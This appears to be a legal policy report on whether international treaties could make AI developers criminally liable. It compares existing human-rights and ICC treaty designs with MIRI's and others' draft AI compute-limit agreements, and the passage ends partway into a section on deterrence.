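# Individual criminal liability for AI developers under international treaties

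## How treaties make states or individuals responsible

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and most treaties place duties on states alone. When a government breaks one, other governments can protest, retaliate or bring a claim, and the offending government may have to pay compensation, but nobody goes to prison. A smaller number of treaties also make individuals liable, by obliging states to prosecute people who commit certain acts or by creating an international court that can try them. Much of the experience with such treaties comes from those on torture, genocide and war crimes. A few recent proposals would apply the same idea to people who build advanced AI systems in breach of an international agreement.

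Suppose a treaty bans training AI models above a certain size, and a company trains one anyway. The government that let it happen has probably broken the treaty. Whether the chief executive who approved the training run or the engineers who carried it out have also committed a crime depends on how the treaty was drafted. Drafters can copy one of three designs from existing treaties.

### Treaties that bind only the state

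*Ratification and Human Rights Prosecutions* (Dancy and Sikkink, 2012) contrasts two models of accountability. Under the ordinary model, "state accountability", the state answers for the violation, provides the remedy and pays the damages. Under "individual criminal accountability", a court tries the people responsible and can imprison them. In shorthand, a treaty with no clause requiring the prosecution of individuals is a state-only treaty, and one that requires or provides for it is an individual-liability treaty.

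The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, makes only states responsible, although it prohibits serious conduct such as torture. Article 2(3) obliges each state to ensure that anyone whose rights are violated gets "an effective remedy", even if the violator was acting in an official capacity. The article does not require a criminal trial. It allows "judicial, administrative or legislative authorities" to decide the victim's claim, so on its wording a state could comply by paying the victim without charging anyone. A victim who gets nothing can in some cases petition the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the covenant, but the petition is against the state, not the police officer or minister. Regional human rights courts also hear cases against states rather than individuals. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found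 Honduras responsible for disappearances in 1988, it ordered the state to compensate the families.

The line between the two kinds of treaty can shift, because courts and UN bodies keep reinterpreting old texts. As Dancy and Sikkink describe, lawyers have increasingly read the duty to provide a remedy as a duty to provide a legal one, and UN guidelines of 2006 explicitly refer to a duty to prosecute gross violations that are also international crimes. The Inter-American Court went furthest, holding that amnesty laws shielding violators from trial were contrary to the American Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has not gone as far. An AI agreement with no clause on individuals might therefore acquire a duty to prosecute later on, but this would be slow and would need a standing court or committee to interpret the agreement. The American Convention came into force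 in 1978, and the ruling against Peru's amnesty came in 2001.

### Treaties that oblige states to prosecute

The clearest example of the second design is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, which dates from 1984. Articles 4 to 8 fit together as a sequence:

- Article 4 contains the duty to criminalise. Each state must "ensure that all acts of torture are offences under its criminal law", and the duty extends to attempts and to complicity.
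- Article 5 tells each state which cases its courts must be able to hear.
- Article 6 deals with taking a suspect into custody and making a first inquiry.
- Article 7 contains the duty to extradite or prosecute. A state that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite him must "submit the case to its competent authorities for the purpose of prosecution".
- Article 8 makes torture an offence for which states can extradite.

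These duties all fall on states. National courts try torturers under national statutes, which also set the penalties. A country that never passes such a statute breaches the convention, and its prosecutors may have no crime to charge. An AI agreement on this model would require each government to make prohibited training a crime. The chief executive would then face a charge under American, French or Japanese law, and the penalties could differ a good deal between countries.

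Article 7 also requires only that the state submit the case to prosecutors, who then decide as they would for any ordinary serious offence. If they review the case in good faith and find too little evidence, they can drop it without putting the state in breach. This is sensible, since no treaty should force a trial without evidence, but it makes a breach hard to prove. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a prosecutor dropped a case because it was weak or to protect a favoured domestic company.

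Article 5 provides for universal jurisdiction, the power to try a crime committed abroad, by a foreigner, against foreigners. Criminal courts usually deal with crimes committed on their own country's territory or by its own nationals. Under article 5(2), a state must give its courts power over a suspected torturer who is merely present in its territory, unless it extradites him. Dancy and Sikkink describe this as delegating enforcement to both the state where the violation occurred and the foreign state where the perpetrator now lives. They call this enforcement by national courts "horizontal", as opposed to the "vertical" enforcement of an international court sitting above states.

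In the AI example, an engineer who trained a banned model in one country would risk arrest after moving to another, even if the first country's government had approved the training. This risk arises only if the engineer travels to a country that has joined the treaty and is willing to anger the engineer's government.

Some individual-liability treaties do not go this far. The Genocide Convention of 1948 provides for trial in the state where the genocide took place or before an international tribunal. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the conduct of war, call on each state to try those who commit the gravest breaches in its own courts or hand them to another state for trial. A 2006 convention on enforced disappearance has provisions almost identical to those on torture. Dancy and Sikkink point out that in human rights law such clauses cover only a small set of acts, mainly killing, torture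 and similar violations of what they call physical integrity rights. Training a large AI model is a very different act, and copying the clause into an AI treaty would not create the near-universal revulsion that torture attracts.

### From signature to a national courtroom

A treaty of any of these kinds binds only the states that join it. A government normally signs the treaty first, which signals an intention to join, and later ratifies it, which makes it binding on the country. Ratification can take years or never happen. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, under President Clinton, but has not become a member. According to a passage reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, Clinton said at the time that he would advise his successor not to send the treaty to the Senate until American concerns had been met.

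When a state ratifies a treaty, it can often attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular clause or accepts it only in a modified form. Two parties to the same treaty can therefore have different obligations. For example, a state could join an AI agreement for its other benefits but enter a reservation to the clause on prosecuting its own citizens. A treaty can forbid reservations, as article 120 of the Rome Statute does, but a government that objects to one clause must then accept it or stay out of the treaty.

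Whether a judge can apply a treaty also depends on how it enters domestic law. In a monist system, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law directly, while in a dualist system, parliament must first pass a statute. Dancy and Sikkink give Argentina and Uruguay as monist examples and the United Kingdom as a dualist one. Ireland followed the dualist method with its *Criminal Justice (United Nations Convention Against Torture) Act, 2000*, which annexed the English text of the convention and gave Irish courts an offence of torture to apply. Where the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is not part of domestic law, the Human Rights Committee can only invite the state to consider incorporating it, in wording that the Danish Institute for Human Rights reproduces.

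Dancy and Sikkink expected treaties to lead to more prosecutions in monist countries and in countries where victims or campaign groups can start a criminal case or join the public prosecutor's. Such groups tend to know the treaties better than an ordinary prosecutor does. The expectation is reasonable, but they could not test it directly because no complete list existed of which countries belong in which category. The advantage of monism is also limited, because a clause like article 4 of the Convention against Torture requires the state to create an offence but does not fix a penalty. Even in a monist country, a judge will generally need national legislation to sentence someone.

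### An international court with power over persons

Under the third design, an international court tries individuals without relying on national courts, at least in principle. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which began work in 2002 and tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Article 25(1) of the statute gives the court "jurisdiction over natural persons", meaning human beings, so it cannot try a company. Article 25(2) makes anyone who commits one of these crimes "individually responsible". If training a banned model were a crime under the statute, prosecutors could charge the chief executive and the engineers, but not the corporation that employed them and owned the computers. Under article 25(4), convicting them would not affect the responsibility of the state.

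Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime directly, order it or knowingly help with it. But only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can be guilty of aggression, meaning the launching of an unlawful war, so ordinary soldiers will not face trial for it, though senior commanders may. An AI treaty could similarly make executives liable but not engineers.

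Under the rule of complementarity in article 17, the court must leave a case to any state with jurisdiction that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. The same applies if the state has investigated and decided not to prosecute. The signs of unwillingness are proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence or impartiality, where these are inconsistent with a real intent to bring the person to justice. Inability means that the national justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that the state cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence. South Africa's implementing act, which Derechos reproduces, sets the same order of priority. South African courts come first where possible, and the international court steps in if the national prosecutors decline or cannot act. The shielding test is meant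 for cases such as a quick, lenient trial that a country stages to protect its leading AI laboratory.

None of this applies to AI training today. Article 22 requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly, and a definition "shall not be extended by analogy". States that wanted to use the court to enforce an AI agreement would have to amend its list of crimes. Members have done this before, for instance by adding laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but the listed crime is "employing" the weapon, and building one is not listed. A ban on training a model would be a larger step than it might seem, because it would prohibit building something rather than using it.

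### Who is outside the court

Membership is the other obstacle. The court had 125 member states on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). That count includes seven that have begun to leave: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Chad, Venezuela, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan. Withdrawal takes a year, so the number may fall during 2027, though governments can cancel before then. Hungary gave notice in June 2025 and, as the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records, cancelled it on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have left. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have never been members.

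The court can still have jurisdiction over citizens of states that have not joined. Under article 12, it can act if the conduct took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's national. A state that has not joined can also accept the court's jurisdiction by formal declaration. Ukraine did this before it became a member in January 2025, which allowed the court to issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine, although Russia is not a member. If the statute covered banned training runs under the usual rules on jurisdiction, the court could prosecute an American engineer for work at a data centre in Japan, which is a member. It could not prosecute the same engineer for the same work in Texas unless the UN Security Council referred the matter, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral.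 The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese and do much of their work at home, so without a referral the court would lack jurisdiction over much of the work an AI treaty would need to cover.

A warrant also does not guarantee an arrest, because the court relies on member states to hand suspects over and they sometimes refuse. Tajikistan did not arrest Putin when he visited in 2025, and The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025) reports that Hungary refused to arrest the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. However, the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November 2026.

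The United States has gone from staying out of the court to trying to shut it down. Arab News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* describes a US campaign, announced in July 2026, to persuade members to withdraw. Chad's foreign minister said an American official asked his country in a call on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later. On 9 October the US government imposed sanctions on the whole court. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) cites press reports that some members have suggested concessions, including limits on the court's power over nationals of non-member states and an exemption for heads of state. The first concession would remove the court's power over even the engineer in Japan. Neither could happen quickly, because two-thirds of the members would have to approve an amendment and states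 would then have to ratify it, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), which cites an estimate that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest.

### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

States are drafting one new treaty on individual liability, which covers crimes against humanity. These are acts such as murder, torture and enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The Rome Statute lets the court in The Hague try them, but Human Rights Watch's *Support Builds to Protect Children from Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) notes that no dedicated treaty commits states to prosecute or extradite those responsible, although treaties do so for genocide and war crimes. The new treaty would add that commitment, following the torture convention's approach rather than the Rome Statute's.

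The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished draft articles on crimes against humanity in 2019, but the General Assembly did not decide to call a negotiating conference until December 2024. Preparatory talks opened in January 2026, and 63 countries proposed amendments. More than 80 states spoke when the General Assembly's legal committee debated the project on 12 and 13 October. The conference is due to meet in 2028 and 2029, and *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel 2026) gives 2029 as the planned completion date. On that schedule, the text would be finished fifteen years after the commission took up the subject, even though hardly any government publicly defends the acts it covers. Ratification would come after that.

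The draft convention would require states to make crimes against humanity an offence in national law, establish jurisdiction over it, and prosecute or extradite suspects. It would not create a new court. Amnesty International's *International Justice Day and Days to Come* presents this as an attraction for governments that dislike the International Criminal Court, because their own prosecutors would decide whom to charge. Some of those governments are unpersuaded and suspect that the convention would bring in the court's rules indirectly.

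China's delegate, quoted in Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* (2026), argued that the definition should not simply copy the Rome Statute, since more than a third of UN members have not joined it. He also argued that the text should respect state officials' immunity from prosecution, and insisted that the preparatory talks are not yet formal treaty negotiations. Immunity matters because crimes against humanity often require the involvement of officials, so a convention that exempted them would leave out many of the people it is meant to punish.

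There is also a dispute about who would check that states comply. The draft articles create no monitoring body and rely on cooperation between states and a procedure for one state to bring a dispute against another. The International Commission of Jurists' *Developing the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* (2026) calls this framework "arguably toothless" and sets out options for a monitoring body. The weakest version would offer guidance on interpretation, technical help and training. A stronger one could open inquiries, and the strongest could also rule on complaints from individuals. 24.kg's *Начаты переговоры по созданию конвенции о преступлениях против человечности* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also asked delegates to consider creating a treaty body.

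The commission expects resistance to a monitoring body, for political reasons and for lack of money. The UN's financial crisis already led the Human Rights Committee to hold an emergency meeting with states in July 2025 because the committee's survival was under threat. But the case for some kind of monitor is especially strong for this type of treaty, because when a state fails to prosecute, there is usually no dramatic event to report, only a case that was never opened. Without a monitor, the draft leaves it to other governments to question the failure, and one of them would have to care enough to start a formal dispute.

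## What proposed AI agreements say about individuals

Several groups outside government have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful AI systems can become. None of the drafts discussed here obliges states to prosecute people who break the limits. The two that come closest are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They require penalties for individual researchers but let each government decide whether those penalties are criminal. MIRI argues that building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe if done with present methods.

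### MIRI's first draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so a diplomatic conference would probably fix some of the problems below. The problems still matter because negotiators in a hurry may well start from an existing text.

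Article IV limits training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before the runs start, and smaller runs need no approval. These limits are low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum.

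Article IV binds the state, which must not conduct such runs or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. A company that trains a larger model does not itself breach the treaty.

Article VIII restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the compute limit. The restricted topics include improved training methods, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would sort this work into "controlled" research, which can continue under monitoring, and "banned" research. States must not assist or share banned research, for example by teaching or publishing it. The clause again binds only states, so a professor at a private university who taught or published banned research would face a penalty only if national law provided one.

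Article IX of the MIRI draft is the first to provide for penalties on individuals. Each state must create or empower a domestic agency that will "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting Restricted Research". The penalties must be proportionate and sufficient to deter, and the state must change its statutes if necessary. A state could comply by imprisoning offenders, fining them or barring them from the profession. The draft therefore doesn't require states to make the research a crime, as the Convention against Torture does for torture. In this report's terms it is a state-only treaty, although it goes further towards individual liability than most.

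The clause also covers only restricted research and doesn't mention the compute limits. If a chief executive approved a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using entirely standard methods, that would be the central breach the treaty is meant to prevent, but the executive would not obviously have done any restricted research. Article IV obliges the state to ban the run, and a ban usually needs some sanction behind it, but as worded, the requirement of a sufficient deterrent does not apply to that ban. In another respect the clause is too broad, because "restricted" includes controlled research, so states would have to deter work that the treaty allows under supervision. Defence lawyers would notice this, though it is probably a drafting error.

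Another provision would cause trouble if a country copied it into its criminal law. Under article III, the agency's director-general can change the compute limits immediately when delay would create a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days before the agency's executive council has to approve it. This is sensible for a technical rule in a fast-moving field but much harder to accept for a crime, since an engineer could start a lawful training run on Monday and be committing an offence by continuing it on Tuesday. National legislators could require notice or let people finish runs already under way, but the draft does not provide for either.

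Article II provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". In a dispute between governments, this prevents a state from excusing such development by claiming it had another aim. In a criminal trial, the same assumption would relieve the prosecution of proving what the accused intended, and many courts would refuse to apply it.

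The most detailed provisions on individuals protect them. Article X covers whistleblowers, including employees, contractors and their families. States must prevent retaliation against them, such as dismissal, imprisonment or "civil or criminal actions", and must offer them asylum. The draft does not settle whether an engineer who worked on a secret training run for a year and then reported it could be prosecuted. The ban on retaliatory criminal action could be read to protect the engineer, but a prosecutor could argue that a charge for the original offence is not retaliation. An explicit promise of immunity or a reduced sentence would clarify the engineer's position.

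A state that fails to control its developers faces heavier consequences than the developers do. Under article XI, the executive council can require the state to give up AI hardware, or can call for sanctions. As a last resort, article XII allows cyber operations and military strikes on AI facilities, against states outside the treaty as well as members. The draft does not require a state to arrest a person who ran such a facility in another country, even if that person enters its territory.

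### The US–China version

Scher and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team published a longer version in November 2025. They designed it for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. It has the same compute limits but narrower restrictions on research. It bans only research that would advance general capabilities towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

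The later draft leaves Article IX nearly unchanged, and each country must still impose deterrent penalties on researchers and organisations. Monitoring of individuals is slightly milder. The earlier draft suggested tracking the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics, while the later one mentions only their employment. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's home state could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct.

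In their commentary, which would not bind anyone, Scher and colleagues write that penalties "may need to be severe" to deter people. This is the clearest statement in either document about how harshly states should treat individuals. Scher and colleagues also want to use rewards, modeled on the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. They note that an AI agreement might leave researchers without jobs.

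Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. If that is right, a criminal law aimed at these researchers would apply to a small and fairly visible group, which an agency could track more easily. But millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Chip monitoring would be of little use against such a project, so the state would rely more on informants and the threat of punishment.

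Enforcement between the two governments is also a problem. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the executive council decides unanimously. If that rule also applied to a complaint that China's penalties were too weak to deter anyone, or that American prosecutors had ignored a breach, the accused government could block the finding. But the other side might then retaliate or withdraw, and that risk may be a stronger incentive to comply than a finding.

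Neither version specifies which courts can hear a case or requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects, as articles 5 and 7 of the Convention against Torture do. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Their text holds each of the three states responsible for stopping its part of the activity, but it doesn't settle which of them should try the employee or whether the others must hand over evidence.

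Ordinary extradition treaties would not reliably fill the gap. Most require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, usually one serious enough to carry a prison sentence. If the United States imprisoned people for banned training and the employee's country only fined companies for it, the conduct would not meet that requirement. To make article IX impose criminal liability on individuals, the drafters would need to define the offence and its mental element, extend it to the compute limits, give courts jurisdiction over work done remotely, and add a duty to extradite or prosecute.

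### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

To show that governments have punished this sort of conduct before, Scher and colleagues cite "the Enforcement chapter (18) of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act", which they describe as including fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures. MIRI repeats the citation in its summary. But section 18 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* contains definitions, and the penalties are in sections 10 and 16. The drafters were probably looking at the current act, which consists of the 1946 law as amended in 1954 and since, according to a note in an updated text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2025).

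The wrong chapter number is a minor error, but the 1946 penalties were also harsher than the description implies. Anyone who disclosed restricted nuclear data with intent to injure the United States could face execution or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who disclosed it to secure an advantage for a foreign nation could be imprisoned for up to twenty years, and someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used in either way, for up to ten. Congress removed the death penalty for these offences in 1969, and the current maximum, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, is life imprisonment.

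All these penalties depend on the person's state of mind. An employee or contractor who knowingly passes restricted data to someone not authorised to receive it, with no further purpose, faces a fine of at most $12,500 and no prison term under the specific offence in the U.S. Code. An AI developer who broke a compute limit would usually be trying to beat a competitor, unlike a spy or a careless clerk, and the 1946 act gives little guidance on how severely to punish such a person.

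The act also did not ban research. Section 6 made it unlawful to manufacture an atomic weapon without authorisation, but expressly did not "prohibit research activities" on military weapons. Section 7, on licences for using atomic energy, also exempted research and development. Congress controlled nuclear materials, the building of devices and the sharing of information. Article VIII of MIRI's proposed agreement would forbid some of the research itself, which goes further than the precedent supports.

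Prosecutions under section 10 also needed the "express direction of the Attorney General". This rule was reasonable because a trial might expose the secrets the section was meant to protect. A similar rule for AI would let a minister stop a case against a national champion without publicly explaining why.

Another provision of American nuclear law is a better precedent because it covers people whose position is much closer to that of a manager at an AI company. It applies to "any individual director, officer, or employee" of a firm that builds licensed nuclear facilities or supplies their components. They face up to two years in prison for knowingly and wilfully breaking the rules in a way that significantly impairs an essential component, or could have done so if nobody had noticed. The provision therefore reaches every level of a commercial firm and allows prosecution without an accident.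 For atomic weapons themselves, anyone who breaks the ban has faced at least 25 years in prison since 2004.

These are national laws, and Congress could pass similar ones for AI without a treaty. The reason to put the duty in an agreement would be to make other countries, above all China, do the same.

### Proposals that leave enforcement to governments

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has even less on individuals. It drafted a moratorium on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI later used, with regulation starting at 10²¹. The text is now mainly of historical interest, though its structure has lasted. Article II obliges states to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the cap, and separately to prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. Because the ban covers possession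 and use, a national law implementing the treaty would have to apply to customers as well as developers.

Under article II(5), states must report to the UN Security Council any case in which "an individual or group" may be developing highly dangerous AI, and must investigate credible threats. Each government decides what follows an investigation. Article V requires "appropriate measures" of enforcement, and under article XI each state accepts responsibility for regulating its own developers. Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among his models but did not carry over its requirement that states pass penal legislation.

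*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a new Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development of a model above a compute threshold could continue only while government AI safety institutes were satisfied that the model posed no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. The treaty would also require audits of the developer's security and management. States would "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", and the recommendations include no penalties for individuals.

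A treaty of this kind would be better suited to criminal enforcement than a research ban, because refusing a named official's order to stop is a fairly simple offence. An executive who has received a written order cannot plausibly claim to have miscounted the FLOP or misunderstood a technical category. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose such an offence, but a government could add one when implementing the treaty. MIRI's first draft also lets the international agency order a pause, for training runs between the draft's two thresholds.

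Their review also covers how proposals deal with scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives. The enforcement tools it finds mostly target companies and countries. For example, Trager and others propose that states restrict trade in AI products with countries that fail international certification, and require developers to hold a licence before training large models. A company that loses its licence cannot buy the computing power it needs, and no prosecutor has to prove anything about a particular employee. This may be why so few drafters have seen a need for criminal law.

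### What governments have agreed

Scholefield and colleagues note that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It binds only states, which agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when AI systems violate people's rights. It sets no compute limit and creates no criminal offences. It also excludes national defence, so it would not cover a military project to build superintelligence.

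The European Union's AI Act applies directly to developers, but it is an EU regulation, not a treaty, and is enforced mainly through fines. The maximum fine for prohibited AI systems is €35 million, or more for large companies, depending on their turnover.

Two official initiatives followed in September 2026. The White House announced an Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the companies committed to "self-police" under terms that include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an executive who ignored it would commit no crime. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. Neither government has announced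 any commitment to punish developers. No official text from 2026 appears to propose personal criminal liability under an AI treaty.

The table compares the drafts and the one treaty in this group.

| Text | Who is bound | What it restricts | Penalties for individuals | Extradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | States | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; a broad range of AI and chip research | Each state must deter researchers and organisations; criminal law is optional | No clause |
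| Scher and colleagues | States, led by the US and China | The same compute limits; a narrower range of research | The same duty; the commentary favours severe penalties | None in the article on penalties |
| Miotti | States | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | None specified; each state regulates its own developers | No clause |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States | Development that safety institutes judge too risky | None specified | None proposed |
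| Council of Europe convention | States | AI activities that conflict with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | None | No clause |

### Pearce's case for learning from the International Criminal Court

Most drafters modeled their proposals on arms control, where the typical offender is a government. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce argues that this is the wrong model for enforcement because private companies do most AI development, so a compute cap would in practice regulate corporations and individual researchers. The agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites were designed to deal with states. He therefore recommends studying the International Criminal Court, as the leading international mechanism for enforcing obligations on individuals.

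He argues that an international mechanism is needed because of the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company might train a model unlawfully in a country with weak enforcement and then profit from it elsewhere. Each regulator can inspect what happens on its own territory, but someone also needs to review the company's conduct around the world, and it is unreasonable to expect one regulator to do that.

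Pearce would borrow the International Criminal Court's principle of complementarity and its rules on cooperation. Complementarity would give national authorities the first chance to act, so the drafters of an AI treaty would not have to invent jurisdiction rules from scratch. Part 9 of the Rome Statute, on cooperation, could be a model for requiring countries to help one another when the data centre, the developers and the company are in different places. He also wants drafters to study the court's political history, especially the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

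He raises the main objections himself. The court tries individuals, while the likely offenders under an AI treaty are companies. It deals with genocide and war crimes, which people may reasonably see as far more heinous than "a developer pushing the boundaries of permissible AI development". It is often criticized even for the work it was created to do. He also thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

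The objection about companies is the easiest to answer, since a prosecutor could still charge the people who approved a training run. The offence would have to fit how companies make decisions, with a board approving a budget and dozens of engineers each doing part of the work, but national criminal law regularly deals with this.

The gravity objection is harder to answer. The International Criminal Court can rely, at least in principle, on nearly everyone agreeing that the crimes it prosecutes are monstrous. Someone who trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have harmed nobody, and training with the same amount of compute may have been legal the year before. Whether the conduct seems grave depends almost entirely on whether one accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone. Governments that accept this might regard a deliberate breach as graver than most war crimes, and governments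 that don't would be unlikely to sign the treaty. So the objection may weaken as the treaty becomes more likely, though public opinion in some member countries could lag far behind their governments.

Political feasibility has worsened because the United States has sanctioned the International Criminal Court and is campaigning to persuade members to leave. But Pearce's argument does not depend on the court's survival. He concludes that an AI treaty should have "some form of non-compliance penalty" and gives the AI Act's system of fines as an example, which is a much milder measure than prosecuting executives in The Hague.

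That modesty is a problem for his argument. Complementarity gives national authorities the first chance to act, and it works because an international court can step in if they don't. Without such a body, a government could protect its favourite AI company. The cooperation rules are also limited, since they bind only members, and even members have refused to make arrests. The trade restrictions proposed by Trager and others look more promising for closing the loophole that worries him most. A company that cannot sell its model in the large markets loses much of the profit from training it elsewhere, even if its chief executive is never arrested.

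### Creating a new international crime

MIRI does raise the possibility of international criminal law, but only in a footnote. In both of its drafts it suggests that states might extend crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". ASI is artificial superintelligence. (Both footnotes date the Rome Statute to 1988, ten years too early.)

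Crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. The footnote's proposed wording would also require showing that a researcher deliberately sought superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth." Public statements might be enough to prove that he sought superintelligence, since several AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Proving the rest would be close to impossible, because nearly everyone in the field believes, or at least claims, that the technology will benefit humanity. The wording would therefore cover someone who intends to destroy the world but not a reckless company, which worries MIRI much more.

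Others have looked for a new crime instead. "Omnicide", the killing of all human beings, came into use during the Cold War to describe the likely result of nuclear war. Existing law covers it poorly. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone who endangers everybody equally has not singled out a group. Because nobody would survive a completed omnicide to prosecute it, a law against it could only work by punishing attempts, preparation or the creation of danger.

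*Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, argues for an offence of "postericide", meaning intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is fit to bring about the near-extinction of humanity. A person could be guilty even if no catastrophe happened and they had not wanted one. Recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, suits AI development much better than MIRI's footnote does. Some developers have spoken openly about the risk. For example, Miotti quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisational catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 25 per cent.

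The phrase "fit to bring about" is a problem because a court would have to decide whether a particular training run could have led to near-extinction, when experts disagree widely about whether any could. A compute limit avoids that argument, because the prosecution only needs to show that the run exceeded it. However, the simpler offence carries less moral weight. "Breach of a computing threshold" sounds like a regulatory matter, and states may be unwilling to extradite anyone for it.

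The history of ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, suggests how long it might take to add any new crime to international law. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, used the word at the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. The Rome Statute of 1998 covers severe environmental damage only as a war crime. In 2021 an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a peacetime definition: unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe damage that is either widespread or long-term. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute in September 2024. More than fifty years after Palme's speech, it is still not one of the International Criminal Court's four crimes.

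The panel's definition would still be a useful model for AI. As with postericide, a person could be punished for creating a danger even if no harm has occurred. An act can also qualify by being "unlawful", so the crime can be based partly on rules set elsewhere. An AI offence could similarly apply to people who break the limits in an AI treaty while knowing that the result is likely to be dangerous. This would combine a clear rule with some of the seriousness that merely exceeding a compute limit lacks.

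Ecocide also has advantages that an AI crime would not. People can see a poisoned river but not a banned training run. The countries leading the ecocide campaign are suffering the damage themselves, whereas those with the most to lose from an AI ban are among the most powerful in the world. The crime of aggression is perhaps a closer comparison, since it also threatened to restrict powerful governments. The Rome Statute included it from the beginning, but states did not agree on a definition until 2010 or let the court prosecute it until 2018.

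Even if the Rome Statute were amended to add a crime on AI, the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction would have a large gap. Under article 121(5), a new crime takes effect only for the members that accept it. If a member declines, the court cannot try that crime when the member's nationals commit it or when it happens on the member's territory. Japan, for example, could stay in the court and refuse the amendment. The court could then not try Japanese engineers for the new crime, or anyone who committed it at a data centre in Japan.

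## Why naming individuals might help, and why it might backfire

Criminal liability would make an AI treaty harder to negotiate, so drafters need some reason to think it would change what developers do. The obvious reason is that prison is a stronger deterrent to executives than fines are to companies.

### Fines, prison and the person who decides

In the standard economic account, a penalty deters when its probability multiplied by its severity is greater than the gain from the offence. A company that expects a large enough fine has a strong reason to control its staff, so it isn't obvious why the state should punish them too.

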